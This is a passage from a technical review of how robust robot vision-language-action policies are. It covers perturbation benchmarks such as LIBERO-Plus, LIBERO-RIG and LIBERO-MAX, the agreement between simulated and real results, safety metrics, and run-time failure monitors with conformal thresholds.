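LIBERO-VPro moves the target a short distance and puts another object in its old place, with everything in full view. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97% to 4%, and π0.5's fell from 97% to 22%. When an extra object merely shared the target's colour or shape, both models still succeeded at least 88% of the time. After the swap, the gripper touched only the wrong object much more often, which also suggests that the models reach for the target's old position.

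Fei and colleagues found similar behaviour in LIBERO-Plus. Several models did almost as well when extra objects appeared on the table, but much worse when the target moved. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded almost as often without any instruction. When the instruction named a different object from the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to reach for the original object.

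Policies can memorise movements as well as positions. LIBERO-VPro changed the starting situation so that the usual movements no longer worked, for instance by closing a normally open container, which the arm then had to open first. The models succeeded in only 37–46% of episodes across these tests and others in which the object lay in an unusual pose.

LIBERO-VPro treats its object-masking results as a diagnosis and doesn't simply count higher success as better. A tester can check whether a robot is relying on memory by moving the target between trials while keeping it fully visible. If the success rate drops sharply, a good result with the target masked is weak evidence that the robot can handle occlusion. A warehouse robot that reaches its charging dock with half the lens covered might be repeating a familiar route, and could drive past the dock if staff moved it by a metre.

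Remembering where an object is becomes a fault when the robot learned the position in training, because that position stays the same wherever the object is now. The warehouse robot's record of a worker behind a pallet comes from the current drive and can change when the worker moves.

### Moved cameras and altered hardware

Newer policies handle camera changes better than the first models tested on LIBERO-Plus, but these changes still cause some of their largest losses. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent policies on the LIBERO-Plus test set. "Industrial" refers to the companies that released some of the policies; the tasks are LIBERO's. The six policies averaged 58% success under camera changes and 60% under changes to the robot, compared with 95% under new lighting. LIBERO-Plus changes the robot by altering the arm's starting joint angles, although *IndustrialVLA-Bench*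 describes this as a change of appearance or body.

Results on unchanged tasks were a poor guide to these losses. All six policies scored between 96.5% and 98.1% on standard LIBERO, but the top policy, Xiaomi-Robotics-0, fell to 40% under camera changes. NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7 scored 98% on standard LIBERO and 38% when the arm started in a new posture. Only three of the six runs met the benchmark's standard for strict comparison, but the pattern also holds within those three. Their standard LIBERO scores differ by 1.4 points, and their average scores under the six non-language changes differ by 14.6 points.

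The LIBERO-Plus test set is also harder than a random sample of changed scenes. Its makers generated 14,000 candidate tasks, removed those that all or most of their baseline models could solve, and balanced the rest, which left 10,030. One policy in *RoboSeed* (2026) completed 96.75% of standard LIBERO and 80% of this set without extra training. If it could also have solved every removed task, it would have scored 86% on the original 14,000. The filtering helps distinguish good models, but the scores don't estimate how often a policy would fail in real use.

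LIBERO-RIG changes the robot and its mounting but not the task. Its eleven changes include a moved camera, a different lens, a twisted wrist camera, a shifted base, worn gripper pads and a control loop that runs at the wrong rate. Cui and colleagues tested nine models at five severity levels, with 500 episodes in each condition. For the eight models that ran every group of tasks, average success fell from 93% without changes to 91% at the first level, 77% at the third and 51% at the fifth. Only the first level stayed within the 5% loss they had set as tolerable.

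Moving the fixed camera reduced success the most, to 45% at the middle severity. Other faults leave the image unchanged. For example, if the calibration between camera and arm is wrong, the hand moves at an angle when commanded to go straight ahead. This error cut π0.5's average success over the five severities from 97% to 75%.

X-VLA, another of the nine, lost less than one point to the same fault. It outputs the pose the hand should reach, while many other policies output a small movement relative to the current pose. Cui and colleagues suggest that a fixed goal lets the arm keep correcting the remaining error, whereas errors in relative movements can add up. But X-VLA's success rate fell to 30% when the fixed camera moved.

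### Changes in the middle of a task

In most of these tests, the camera position or lighting is changed before the first image, but a real camera can also get knocked halfway through a job. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran 8,000 pairs of rollouts with each of 14 policies. Both runs in a pair began with identical actions. When the hand came near the target, one run continued undisturbed while the other had a single change, such as a moved target, a shifted camera, sudden image noise or a new obstacle.

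Every policy's success rate fell, by between 11 and 26 percentage points. When disturbed, policies failed between 21% and 56% of the tasks they had completed undisturbed. Moving the target lowered success the most for 11 of the 14 policies. Image noise was worse for some of the others, and it cut the success rate of Fast-WAM, a world-action model, from 43% to 0.3%.

Zhang and colleagues also compared a camera shift at the start of a task with the same shift midway. X-VLA succeeded in 68% of tasks with the normal view, 1% with the shift at the start and 12% with the shift midway. The figures for π0.5 were 80%, 51% and 55%. The later shift was less harmful, presumably because the arm had already moved part of the way with a familiar view. A robot that loses its view at start-up may therefore do worse than one that loses it near its goal, so a test should cover both.

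Taking in new images more often did not eliminate the performance loss caused by disturbances. Many policies carry out several actions before they process the next image, and Zhang and colleagues varied that interval. In all 18 combinations of policy and interval they tried, the disturbed runs did worse than the undisturbed ones. X-VLA succeeded in 11% of the disturbed runs with a new image after every two actions, against 39% with a new image after every 16. Two other policies did best at intervals in between.

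### Why the scores don't form a league table

The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the policies in each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Policies | What changed | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus | 10 | Fixed camera moved | 77–98% | 0–66% |
| LIBERO-MOR | 7 | 10–40% of the image covered | 79–97% | 18–43% |
| LIBERO-VPro | 6 | Target object masked | 93–99% | 81–93% |
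| LIBERO-VPro | 6 | Gripper and contact areas masked | 93–99% | 16–72% |
| LIBERO-VPro | 6 | One camera view missing | 93–99% | 10–29% |
| LIBERO-VPro | 6 | One camera view outdated | 93–99% | 17–35% |
| IndustrialVLA-Bench | 6 | Fixed camera moved | 97–98% | 40–73% |
| LIBERO-RIG | 9 | Fixed camera moved, average of five severities | 84–98% | 12–79% |
| LIBERO-MAX | 14 | One change during the task | 26–80% | 15–67% |

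Rows from different benchmarks are not comparable because the benchmarks cover different policies, set their own severities, and have different starting points. For example, many LIBERO-MAX tasks start with a changed scene from LIBERO-Plus, which is partly why the scores in its "before" column, measured without the midway change, are so low.

The same policy can score very differently across benchmarks. After a camera moved, π0.5 scored 71% in IndustrialVLA-Bench, 74% in LIBERO-RIG, 55% in LIBERO-MAX and 49% on average in LIBERO-MOR. LIBERO-MOR produced the lowest score even though it turned the camera by at most 15 degrees and shifted it by at most 5 cm, while LIBERO-RIG moved it through up to 50 degrees of arc. The unexplained loss in LIBERO-MOR may account for part of its low score. Manufacturers can use these benchmarks to decide which changes to test first, but they have to measure the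 size of the loss on their own robots.

All of these benchmarks use an arm on a fixed base, so none of the percentages applies directly to a robot that drives, walks or flies. The LIBERO results also come from simulation, apart from the 200 real rollouts in LIBERO-VPro. Some causes of the losses probably carry over to mobile robots. Outdated images may matter more to a moving robot, because the warehouse robot covers about 38 cm during the quarter-second delay that did so much harm in LIBERO-MOR. A moved camera may matter less to a walking robot whose training images already shake and tilt with every step.

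The scores also count every failure equally, whether an arm stops short of the bowl or knocks it onto someone's foot. In IndustrialVLA-Bench, Wang and colleagues warn against using their scores to justify unsupervised operation, because the scores don't measure how severe collisions are or how close people stand to the robot.

### What training on perturbed images repairs

The obvious remedy is to train the policy on images like those that made it fail. LIBERO-Plus does this with a training set of more than 20,000 successful rollouts that vary in camera position, lighting, background, image quality, instruction wording and extra objects. It retrains OpenVLA-OFT on this set. Cui and colleagues call the retrained model OFT-Plus and compare it with the original in LIBERO-RIG.

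Retraining raised success from 59% to 79% after the fixed camera moved, from 70% to 87% after it turned, and from 87% to 92% with a different lens. On the other eight hardware changes, the versions with and without retraining scored within two percentage points of each other.

Cui and colleagues conclude that this kind of training doesn't help with faults that leave the image unchanged, such as bad calibration or a wrong control rate. That makes sense, because a policy can learn to correct for a rotated movement frame only from examples in which its commands produce rotated movements. But their results suggest a broader limit, since retraining also made almost no difference when the wrist camera was rotated or the base was shifted, and both of these change the images. Retraining helped only when the new images resembled the added training images.

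The comparison covers only one pair of models. OFT-Plus also had more training data, so some of its gain may come from the number of extra rollouts rather than their variety. Separating the two effects would require training a third version on 20,000 additional ordinary rollouts.

The training set also does little to correct memorised positions. LIBERO-Plus left out rollouts with moved target objects because its automatic method could not generate them reliably, according to its supplement. These rollouts are the most likely to break the link between an object and its usual place. They may have to come from people operating the arm, which costs more than altering a camera angle in software.

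Other repairs leave the training images unchanged. For LIBERO-MAX, Zhang and colleagues cleaned up noisy images before they reached X-VLA, without retraining it. In 300 test cases, this raised success under sudden image noise from 41% to 48%, recovering about a quarter of the loss from the 67% achieved without noise. Cleaning every image worked about as well as cleaning only those that a quality check flagged.

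The policy in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) expresses each movement relative to a local frame that it estimates from the current view, whereas most policies use fixed coordinates. The same reach towards a cup then requires similar output values even if the arm starts elsewhere. On LIBERO-Plus, this policy scored 70% under camera changes and 66% under new starting postures, the two areas where it improved most over earlier methods.

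If a manufacturer trains and tests a robot on the same perturbations, the robot will score well, but the manufacturer will learn little about how it handles other changes. The manufacturer should keep at least one kind of change, such as a twisted wrist camera, out of training and use it only in the final test.

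## How far can a simulated benchmark score be trusted?

Most robustness scores come from simulation because a computer can run thousands of rollouts overnight without anyone getting hurt. But a good score can result from a flaw in the test, and real robots may behave differently from simulated ones.

### What an average hides

For RoboCasa-Shift, Wang and colleagues ran 1,040 rollouts with a single policy, GR00T N1.5. It attempted four household tasks from 20 starting situations each, once undisturbed and once under each of 12 perturbations. It succeeded in 74% of the undisturbed rollouts. Under the mildest camera turn, it gained as many successes as it lost. Dimming the lights to 40% of normal lowered the success rate by only 2.5 percentage points, but it changed the outcome in 18 of the 80 starting situations, with 10 successes lost and 8 gained.

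Some of those changes may mean little, because a slightly different image can change the outcome of a borderline attempt. In a safety function, however, a gain in one place doesn't make up for a loss in another. Suppose dim light makes the warehouse robot miss ten people it used to detect and detect eight it used to miss. The average detection rate hardly changes, but all ten new misses could be at the same loading door. Testers should therefore publish both counts and look at what the new misses have in common.

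Averaging over tasks can also hide a problem. Although the 10-degree camera turn did less harm on average than the 6-degree one, the loss on a pan-soaking task grew from 25 to 35 points. These figures are rough because each task had only 20 pairs, but a manufacturer whose robot does one job needs the result for that job.

Wang and colleagues also recorded how far each run got. The 6-degree camera turn and a light blur each lowered the score by 19 points. Of the runs these changes spoiled, 4 of the 21 with the turned camera failed before the first milestone, compared with 8 of the 22 with the blur, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence from stronger blur is firmer, with 26 of 44 spoiled runs failing before the first milestone at the middle level and all 59 at the highest. The stage of failure matters because a robot that never gets started is usually less dangerous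 than one that fails while carrying a heavy pan.

The task selection may slightly exaggerate the losses. Wang and colleagues screened 16 tasks and kept the four on which the policy succeeded in at least 12 of 20 undisturbed runs. The policy succeeded in 59 of those tasks' 80 screening runs, the same number as in the undisturbed runs of the main comparison, so they may be the same runs. If so, the baseline includes some lucky successes that would not have recurred in a repeat. The effect is probably small, since dimming the lights caused almost no net loss. Two other policies had only one and two successes in 40 undisturbed runs, too few to measure a loss, so all the results describe one policy.

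### A camera that the test leaves alone

The LIBERO-Plus camera test leaves the wrist view undisturbed, so policies can rely on it. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) prevented this in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* by masking the wrist camera during training and testing. A version of π0.5 trained with the fixed camera in its usual place then completed 91% of the standard tasks, but only 17% of those with a moved camera. With both cameras, π0.5 scored 71% on LIBERO-Plus camera changes in IndustrialVLA-Bench. The two versions were trained differently, so the wrist camera may not explain the whole gap. Huang and colleagues also warn against comparing their scores with ordinary LIBERO-Plus results.

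If a robot has two cameras and somebody knocks one out of position, the test with both cameras is closer to what will happen. The masked test measures how well the policy works from the moved view alone, which matters if the other camera fails.

A tester who smears only the warehouse robot's front camera may get a reassuring result because a second camera higher up stays clean. A splash from a puddle might reach only the front camera, but dust will settle on both, so the test should disturb every sensor that the real cause would affect. Repeating the test with the second camera masked shows how much the result depends on that camera.

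In RoboCasa-Shift, the camera turn leaves the wrist view unchanged, while the blur affects all the images. The equal 19-point losses therefore don't show that the policy is equally sensitive to turned and blurred views.

### Training on the test

Huang and colleagues also show that a score can be much higher when the training resembles the test. Retraining π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus's public training data for camera changes raised its success rate with a moved camera from 17% to 75%, but lowered its success rate with the camera in its usual place from 91% to 79%.

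They then rendered training images in pairs, each showing the same moment from the usual camera position and from a different one. Ordinary training on these pairs gave 80% success with a moved camera. Their method, which also penalizes the policy when its intended movements differ between the two images, reached 87%. But they state openly that they drew the new camera positions from the same range as the test positions. The scores show that a policy can learn to handle a known range of positions, but are weak evidence about positions outside it.

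To test camera positions outside the training range, they retrained the policies on part of the range and tested them on the rest. Their method beat ordinary training at sideways angles, distances and rotations more extreme than those it had trained on. For height, it did worse than ordinary training when it was trained with the camera raised by 8 degrees and tested with the camera raised by 15.

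Huang and colleagues found a larger effect on a real arm, with three tasks and ten rollouts per task at each camera position. With ordinary multi-camera training, the arm succeeded in 80 of 90 rollouts at the three positions used in training, but in only 48 of 90 at three new ones. With the new method, it succeeded in 79 and 67. If they had tested only the familiar positions, the two methods would have performed almost the same.

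That experiment withheld only camera positions. Withholding a whole type of perturbation, as recommended in the previous section, is a stricter test. The LIBERO-RIG results support using it, because testing only the three camera changes that retraining helped with would have made the retrained policy look much more robust in general than it was.

A perturbation withheld from training loses its value as a test once developers have seen the results and adjusted the policy to improve them. To prevent this, the manufacturer could ask an outside laboratory to choose the perturbation and keep it secret until the final test. The robot is not trained on the withheld condition, so it makes sense to train on the dirt and low light it will encounter every week and withhold something rarer, such as coloured warning lights.

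### Do simulated and real results agree?

Researchers check a simulator by running the same policies in it and on a real robot. They usually report the *Pearson correlation*, r, which is 1 when the simulated and real success rates lie exactly on a rising straight line. Suppose three policies succeed in 90, 60 and 30% of real trials and in 60, 40 and 20% of simulated ones. Then r is 1, although the simulator understates success by 20 percentage points on average. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of simulated surgery, measures this error separately as the *mean bias error*:

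MBE = [(S₁ − R₁) + … + (S_N − R_N)] / N

where Sᵢ and Rᵢ are the simulated and real success rates in comparison i, and N is the number of comparisons. A pass mark sets a limit on the failure rate, so a simulator with a perfect correlation can still give the wrong verdict.

Other measures concern only the order of the policies. The *Spearman rank correlation* is 1 if the simulator ranks them correctly and −1 if it reverses their order. The *mean maximum rank violation* weights each mistake by its size. For each policy, it takes the largest real-world gap between that policy and any other that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these gaps. If the simulator swapped the two best policies in the example, the gaps would be 30, 30 and 0 points, with a mean of 20.

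*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns a two-to-five-minute video of a real scene into a simulated copy made of many small coloured discs. Across six scenes, the correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.9 and never fell below 0.81. After training on LIBERO, nearly all of the same policies scored between 90 and 95% there, although their performance on the real robot ranged from poor to good.

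PolaRiS reached those figures only after Jain and colleagues briefly trained every policy on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes. Without this step, the correlation was too low to rank the policies. In another experiment, they fed simulated images to policies that controlled a real arm, and concluded that differences in appearance caused most of the mismatch between simulation and reality. Those differences, such as missing shadows between objects, looked slight to humans.

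*REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated and real robots under five perturbations, including visual ones, and reported a strong correlation between simulated and real performance. But the analysis combines results from seven tasks, and part of the correlation may arise because some tasks are easy both in simulation and on real robots. That part would not help a manufacturer choose between policies for one task.

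*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators (REALM, VLA-Arena and SIMPLER) with the same real robot. The table lists its results as "three-simulator study".

| Simulator | Comparison by | Policies | Real trials | Simulated trials | Pearson r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolaRiS | Its developers | 4 | 480 | 1,200 | 0.9 on average |
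| REALM | Its developers | 3 | Nearly 800 | Nearly 800 | Strong (p < 0.001) |
| REALM | Three-simulator study | 5 | 1,115 for all three simulators | 11,800 for all three simulators | 0.79 on average |
| VLA-Arena | Three-simulator study | 5 | As above | As above | 0.73 on average |
| SIMPLER | Three-simulator study | 5 | As above | As above | 0.40 on average |

Agreement was weaker for some changes than for others. When the blur, contrast or lighting changed, the rank correlation with the real robot was 0.7 for SIMPLER, 0.6 for REALM and zero for VLA-Arena. A random ordering of five policies would reach 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The real ranking is also uncertain, because each real success rate comes from about 45 trials. REALM's ranking mistakes were minor, with a mean rank violation of 5 points, compared with 19 for VLA-Arena. These figures are too uncertain to show which simulator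 is best, and none is strong enough to justify choosing a policy for dim light by simulation alone.

Testers who rely on a simulator can also misjudge a robot's main weakness. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by rearranged scenes and then visual changes. REALM reproduced this pattern, but in VLA-Arena rearranged scenes did by far the most harm. Training the policies on ten REALM demonstrations per task improved the average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.88. With 20, however, the simulator matched the real effects of the perturbations less well than with no extra training, probably because the policies had adapted too closely to the simulated tasks.

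Several other simulators have high correlations, but the evidence is narrow. *DREAM* (2026) reports 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks, but with only three policies, a random ordering would be right one time in six. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports 0.91 for four policies on three tasks. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) made its comparison on a single task because recreating a scene exactly in the real world is difficult. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), which uses a learned simulator, found that results correlated well across four tasks, but every run began from a situation like those in the simulator's training data, so it is unclear how the simulator would handle a distribution shift.

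None of this validates a simulated test of a blocked camera. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) simulates camera occlusion, but its correlation of 0.96 with 752 real trials is for picking up objects. Neither REALM nor the three-simulator study tests a covered lens. A simulator that matches real results under normal conditions still needs to be checked under occlusion, because disturbances can change how policies rank. In LIBERO-MOR, Chen and colleagues found that AVA-VLA scored 95% to CogACT's 94% on clean runs, but 50% to CogACT's 58% on perturbed ones.

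The warehouse robot's maker can still use simulation to search for dangerous combinations of dirt, light and clothing, but it then has to repeat a sample of those tests on the real robot, including some that the simulated robot passed. If it repeats only the failures, it will miss any tests that the simulated robot passes but the real robot would fail.

### What a day of physical testing yields

Memmesheimer and colleagues spent three years developing and running tests of the library robot and the two cleaning robots. After a workshop to agree on the measures, they held six one-day evaluations, first under controlled conditions and then in public places. Between four and seven experts attended each event. The safety tests covered emergency stops, obstacle detection and how the robots behaved at drops.

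The six days produced eight scored task runs. At that rate, the 299 trials from the section on pass marks would take more than 220 days. The pace was slow partly because the experts also judged how people got on with the robots, and one cleaning run lasted 41 minutes. A dedicated test lane would be much faster, but panel evaluations like these cannot establish a low failure rate. In the public underpass, one robot avoided every person, suitcase and bin in its only scored run, but a single successful run is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 95%.

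The physical tests revealed problems that controlled conditions had missed. The sweeping robot removed all ten coffee spills in a closed-off part of the underpass, but spread the coffee around in the later public test. With only one run in each setting, nobody can tell whether the surroundings, the spills or a software change caused the difference, and the team had not systematically recorded software versions.

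The park-cleaning robot's own records were a poor measure of its performance. During the 41-minute run in Munich, it picked up 16 of the 23 pieces of litter the panel had laid out. Its log listed 219 items, because it included litter already there and leaves that the software had mistaken for cigarette butts. Testers need to place a known number of targets and count the results themselves.

### When success is dangerous

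Most of the seven pieces that the park robot missed lay in places it had skipped to avoid people, so keeping its distance lowered its task score. Conversely, a robot can complete its task and still behave unsafely, as Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robot arms doing multi-step tasks. They accept robustness as evidence of safety only when it is explicitly linked to reducing a hazard, avoiding unsafe states or keeping failures from spreading.

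Suppose the warehouse robot completes 90 of 100 deliveries with a dirty lens, but in 12 of those 90 it passes within half a metre of a worker at full speed. In nine of the ten failed deliveries it stops in an empty aisle, and in the tenth it hits a worker's foot. Its task success rate is 90%, but only 78 runs are both successful and safe, and 13 are dangerous.

Scores for partial progress don't solve this problem. REALM divides the task of putting an object into a container into five equally weighted stages, from reaching for the object to getting it inside. A robot that reaches for, grasps and lifts a heavy can, then drops it on someone's foot, would score 0.6.

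A safety test therefore has to record different things. For each approach to a person, the warehouse robot's testers should log the smallest distance, the speed at that moment, and the times when the person entered the robot's path, the stop command went out and the wheels stopped. They should also log every contact, with the body part and the force, and every time a human had to step in. Distances also show more than a count of collisions. If the robot stops 60 cm from the mannequin with a clean lens and 10 cm from it with a dirty one, it has hit nothing in either case, but the dirty lens has removed most of the safety margin.

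A simulator can provide the distances and stopping times if its delays and braking match those of the real robot. Forces on a human body are harder to simulate. Jain and colleagues list soft bodies and complex contacts among the things current simulators handle poorly, so the manufacturer has to measure impacts on a physical dummy fitted with force sensors.

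## How can a robot tell that it is outside what it was trained on?

The warehouse robot's person detector can be wrong when a scene is unlike anything in its training data, even if the lens is clean and the video is current. Checks for dirty lenses and frozen frames would not detect this, so engineers add other run-time monitors that score the images, the policy's actions or the network's internal values.

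### Three different questions

Engineers can build a monitor to detect whether the image is unusual, whether the policy is uncertain, or whether the task is about to fail. These conditions often don't coincide. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) recoloured the walls around a simulated robot arm, and the arm succeeded about as often as before. A monitor for unusual images could have flagged all of those runs, including the successful ones.

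A robot can also fail after seeing familiar images. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) had a real arm fold a rope into a pretzel shape. When they turned the rope about its own axis beforehand, the first images looked normal, but the rope bent differently and sprang back after the arm laid it down.

A policy's uncertainty can also be a poor predictor of failure. The warehouse robot's policy may be uncertain whether to steer left or right around a box in the aisle and still get the robot past it. If a worker in a dark coat blends into a dark rack, the policy may drive the robot straight ahead toward the worker with no sign of uncertainty.

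A monitor that predicts task failure also misses the dangers that task scores miss. If engineers train it on delivery results, it learns to classify dangerous runs as successes when they end in a delivery. To protect people, engineers would have to label those runs as failures.

### Scores for an unusual image

Comparing raw pixels works badly, since a tiny camera movement changes nearly all of them. Most monitors use *features*, the list of numbers that a network computes from an image on the way to its output. Let f be the features of the current image, μ the average features over the training data, and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. The *Mahalanobis distance* D is given by

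D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

With a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations from the average. With several, D is also large when the combination of values is unusual. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.9. If both lie one standard deviation above average, D² is about 1. If one lies a standard deviation above average and the other a standard deviation below, D² is 20, although neither value is unusual by itself.

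Distance from an average is a poor measure when the training data form separate groups, such as day and night shifts. An image halfway between the groups can be close to the average and unlike anything in training. A *nearest-neighbour* score uses the distance to the closest training example instead:

s = minᵢ ‖f − fᵢ‖

where fᵢ are the features of training image i. Storing every example takes memory, so some monitors keep only the centres of clusters. A version that Römer and colleagues tested keeps 64.

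An *autoencoder* is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. Engineers train it only on familiar images, so it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. They score how unfamiliar an image is by its *reconstruction error*, ‖x − x̂‖², where x is the image and x̂ is the rebuilt version. However, some unfamiliar images, such as a plain black frame, are easy to rebuild and so get a low score.

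*Random network distillation* uses two networks. One network, g, has fixed random weights. The other, h, learns to reproduce g's arbitrary outputs on familiar data. The score for an input x is ‖h(x) − g(x)‖. Because h has learned to match g only where it had examples, a large score suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

### Scores for an uncertain policy

Engineers can train M copies of a policy from different random starting points and measure how far their actions a₁, …, a_M lie from the mean action ā:

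s = (‖a₁ − ā‖² + … + ‖a_M − ā‖²) / M

*Ensemble disagreement* compares the outputs of several copies of a network trained on the same data, and treats large differences as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. The copies tend to give similar outputs where the training data was enough to determine the answer. But because they share that data, they can also make the same mistake, and running several large networks on a robot takes a lot of computation.

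Many recent policies choose their actions partly at random, so a monitor can sample many actions from one policy for the same image. The variance of these samples can be a misleading measure of the policy's uncertainty. Suppose the robot can pass a box by steering 1 m to the left or 1 m to the right. If half the samples go to each side, the variance is 1 m², although the policy has two clear options. If the samples are spread evenly from 1 m left to 1 m right, the variance is only 0.33 m², although many of them lead into the box.

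*Entropy* ranks these two cases correctly. Divide the range into cells, let p_c be the share of samples in cell c, and compute

H = −Σ p_c · log₂ p_c

With eight cells, the two clear options give 1 bit and the even spread gives 3 bits.

Policies that plan several actions ahead allow a check that takes less computation. If a policy plans 16 actions and carries out eight, the other eight cover the same moments as the first eight of the next plan. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) averages the difference between the two plans and divides it by the range of movement, because a 1 cm disagreement matters more when the arm moves slowly. A robot may have a good reason to change its plan once, so the method smooths the score by giving 90% of the weight to its previous value. A lasting disagreement then takes seven decisions to reach half its full effect on the score.

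To predict failure directly, engineers record successful and failed runs, then train a small network, called a *probe*, to predict the outcome from the policy's internal values.

| Score | Question | What it needs besides the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance | Is the image unusual? | Features of the training data |
| Reconstruction error | Is the image unusual? | An autoencoder |
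| Random network distillation | Is the image unusual? | Two more networks |
| Ensemble disagreement | Is the policy uncertain? | Several trained copies |
| Entropy of sampled actions | Is the policy uncertain? | Many samples per decision |
| Overlap between plans | Is the policy uncertain? | Nothing more |
| Probe | Is the task about to fail? | Recorded successes and failures |

### Deriving the threshold

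*Conformal prediction* is a common way to set the threshold. The tester records the peak score from each of n successful rollouts, because the alarm goes off if the score passes the threshold at any moment. If these rollouts and one new successful rollout are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, the new peak is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 peaks.

Let the threshold be the k-th smallest of the n calibration peaks. The new rollout causes a false alarm only if its peak ranks above k, and n + 1 − k of the n + 1 possible ranks do. If no two peaks are equal,

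P(false alarm) = (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1)

To keep this at or below a chosen level α, k must be at least (n + 1)(1 − α). Rounding up gives

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

With n = 50 and α = 0.05, the product is 48.45, so the threshold is the 49th smallest peak. The false-alarm probability is then 2/51, or 3.9%.

A small calibration set limits how low the false-alarm rate can be set. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful rollouts with α = 0.05, which makes the largest peak the threshold. With 18 rollouts, the formula would still require the 19th peak, which doesn't exist. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), another failure detector, leaves out the correction from n to n + 1 and therefore treats its error level as approximate. With ten rollouts and α = 0.1, leaving it out raises the allowed false-alarm rate from 9% to 18%, because the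 threshold becomes the ninth peak instead of the tenth.

The 3.9% is also an average over all the calibration sets the tester might have collected. An unlucky set gives a threshold that is too low. With 50 rollouts, the true false-alarm rate has a 28% chance of being above 5% and a 3% chance of being above 10%.

The bound applies only to false alarms, on rollouts like those in the calibration set. It does not limit missed failures, because no failed rollouts are used to calculate it, and a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. It also no longer holds in the unfamiliar conditions for which engineers add the monitor, since rollouts there are not exchangeable with the calibration rollouts. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) states this limit. It applies the threshold from ordinary LIBERO tasks unchanged to altered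 ones and relies on experiments alone to judge the results there.

### From a percentage to alarms per hour

As with dirt detectors, even a low false-alarm rate per frame produces many false alarms. At ten frames a second, a rate of 1% means 360 an hour. If frames were independent, any given three would all exceed the threshold once in a million times, so requiring three flagged frames in a row would cut this to about one false alarm every 28 hours.

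But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so whatever raised the score in one usually raises it in the next. Suppose that after a flagged frame, the monitor flags the next one 90% of the time. The 360 flagged frames then form about 36 runs averaging ten frames, and 81% of these runs last at least three frames. That gives 29 false alarms an hour, about 800 times as many as we would expect if frames were independent.

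Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested a probe on OpenVLA. They set its warning threshold at the 95th percentile of single-step scores from undisturbed simulated runs. Warnings were active during only 2.6% of steps, but the probe raised an average of 3.3 separate warnings per episode. Some of these may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 undisturbed episodes in their main experiment.

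A conformal threshold set on each rollout's peak score avoids the problem because its false-alarm rate applies to whole rollouts. The manufacturer still has to convert that rate into false alarms per hour. If the warehouse robot makes 20 deliveries an hour, a 5% false-alarm rate per delivery means an average of one false alarm an hour.

### FIPER's two conditions

Römer and colleagues built a monitor called FIPER that combines an image score with an action score. The image score comes from random network distillation on the policy's image features. The action score is the entropy of sampled actions, added up over the steps of each plan. FIPER sums each score over a sliding window of recent decisions, so that one odd frame has little effect, and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds. Requiring both can't cause more false alarms than using either score alone, so a conformal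 bound on one score's false-alarm rate also holds for the pair.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks. Three were simulated: sorting blocks into boxes, stacking blocks, and pushing a T-shaped piece into position. The other two used real robots, an arm that folded a rope and a mobile robot that pushed a chair under a table. To provoke failures, they changed conditions such as block sizes, target positions and the chair's starting position. They calibrated FIPER using only successful rollouts, 50 for each simulated task and ten for each real one.

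| Monitor | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Average time of correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER | 92% | 35% | 30% of the time limit |
| logpZO (likelihood of image features) | 55% | 16% | 35% |
| STAC (overlap between sampled plans) | 52% | 17% | 42% |
| RND-A (distillation on actions) | 43% | 20% | 34% |
| PCA-kmeans (distance to clusters) | 99% | 76% | 9% |

Early alarms alone don't show that a detector works well. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a detector can raise them by flagging every run immediately, and PCA-kmeans comes close to doing that. Römer and colleagues therefore also use a combined measure, *timestep-wise accuracy*. A failure flagged at time t in a task with time limit T scores 1 − t/T, and a missed failure scores 0. The measure is the average of the mean failure score and the share of successful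 runs not flagged. A detector that flags every run immediately scores 0.5, as does one that never raises an alarm. FIPER scored 0.65, and the four baselines scored between 0.56 and 0.60.

FIPER's detection rate (91% in a separate comparison of thresholds) comes with false alarms in about a third of successful runs. It also depends on a threshold that varies from step to step and is not covered by the conformal bound. With the two types of conformal threshold tested, FIPER flagged only 13% and 16% of successful runs, but only 59% and 72% of failures, and the alarms came after 45–47% of the time limit. Even those false-alarm rates exceeded the intended level, which averaged 5.5%. Römer and colleagues attribute the excess to changed test conditions and suspect that larger calibration sets, kept separate from the training rollouts, would help.

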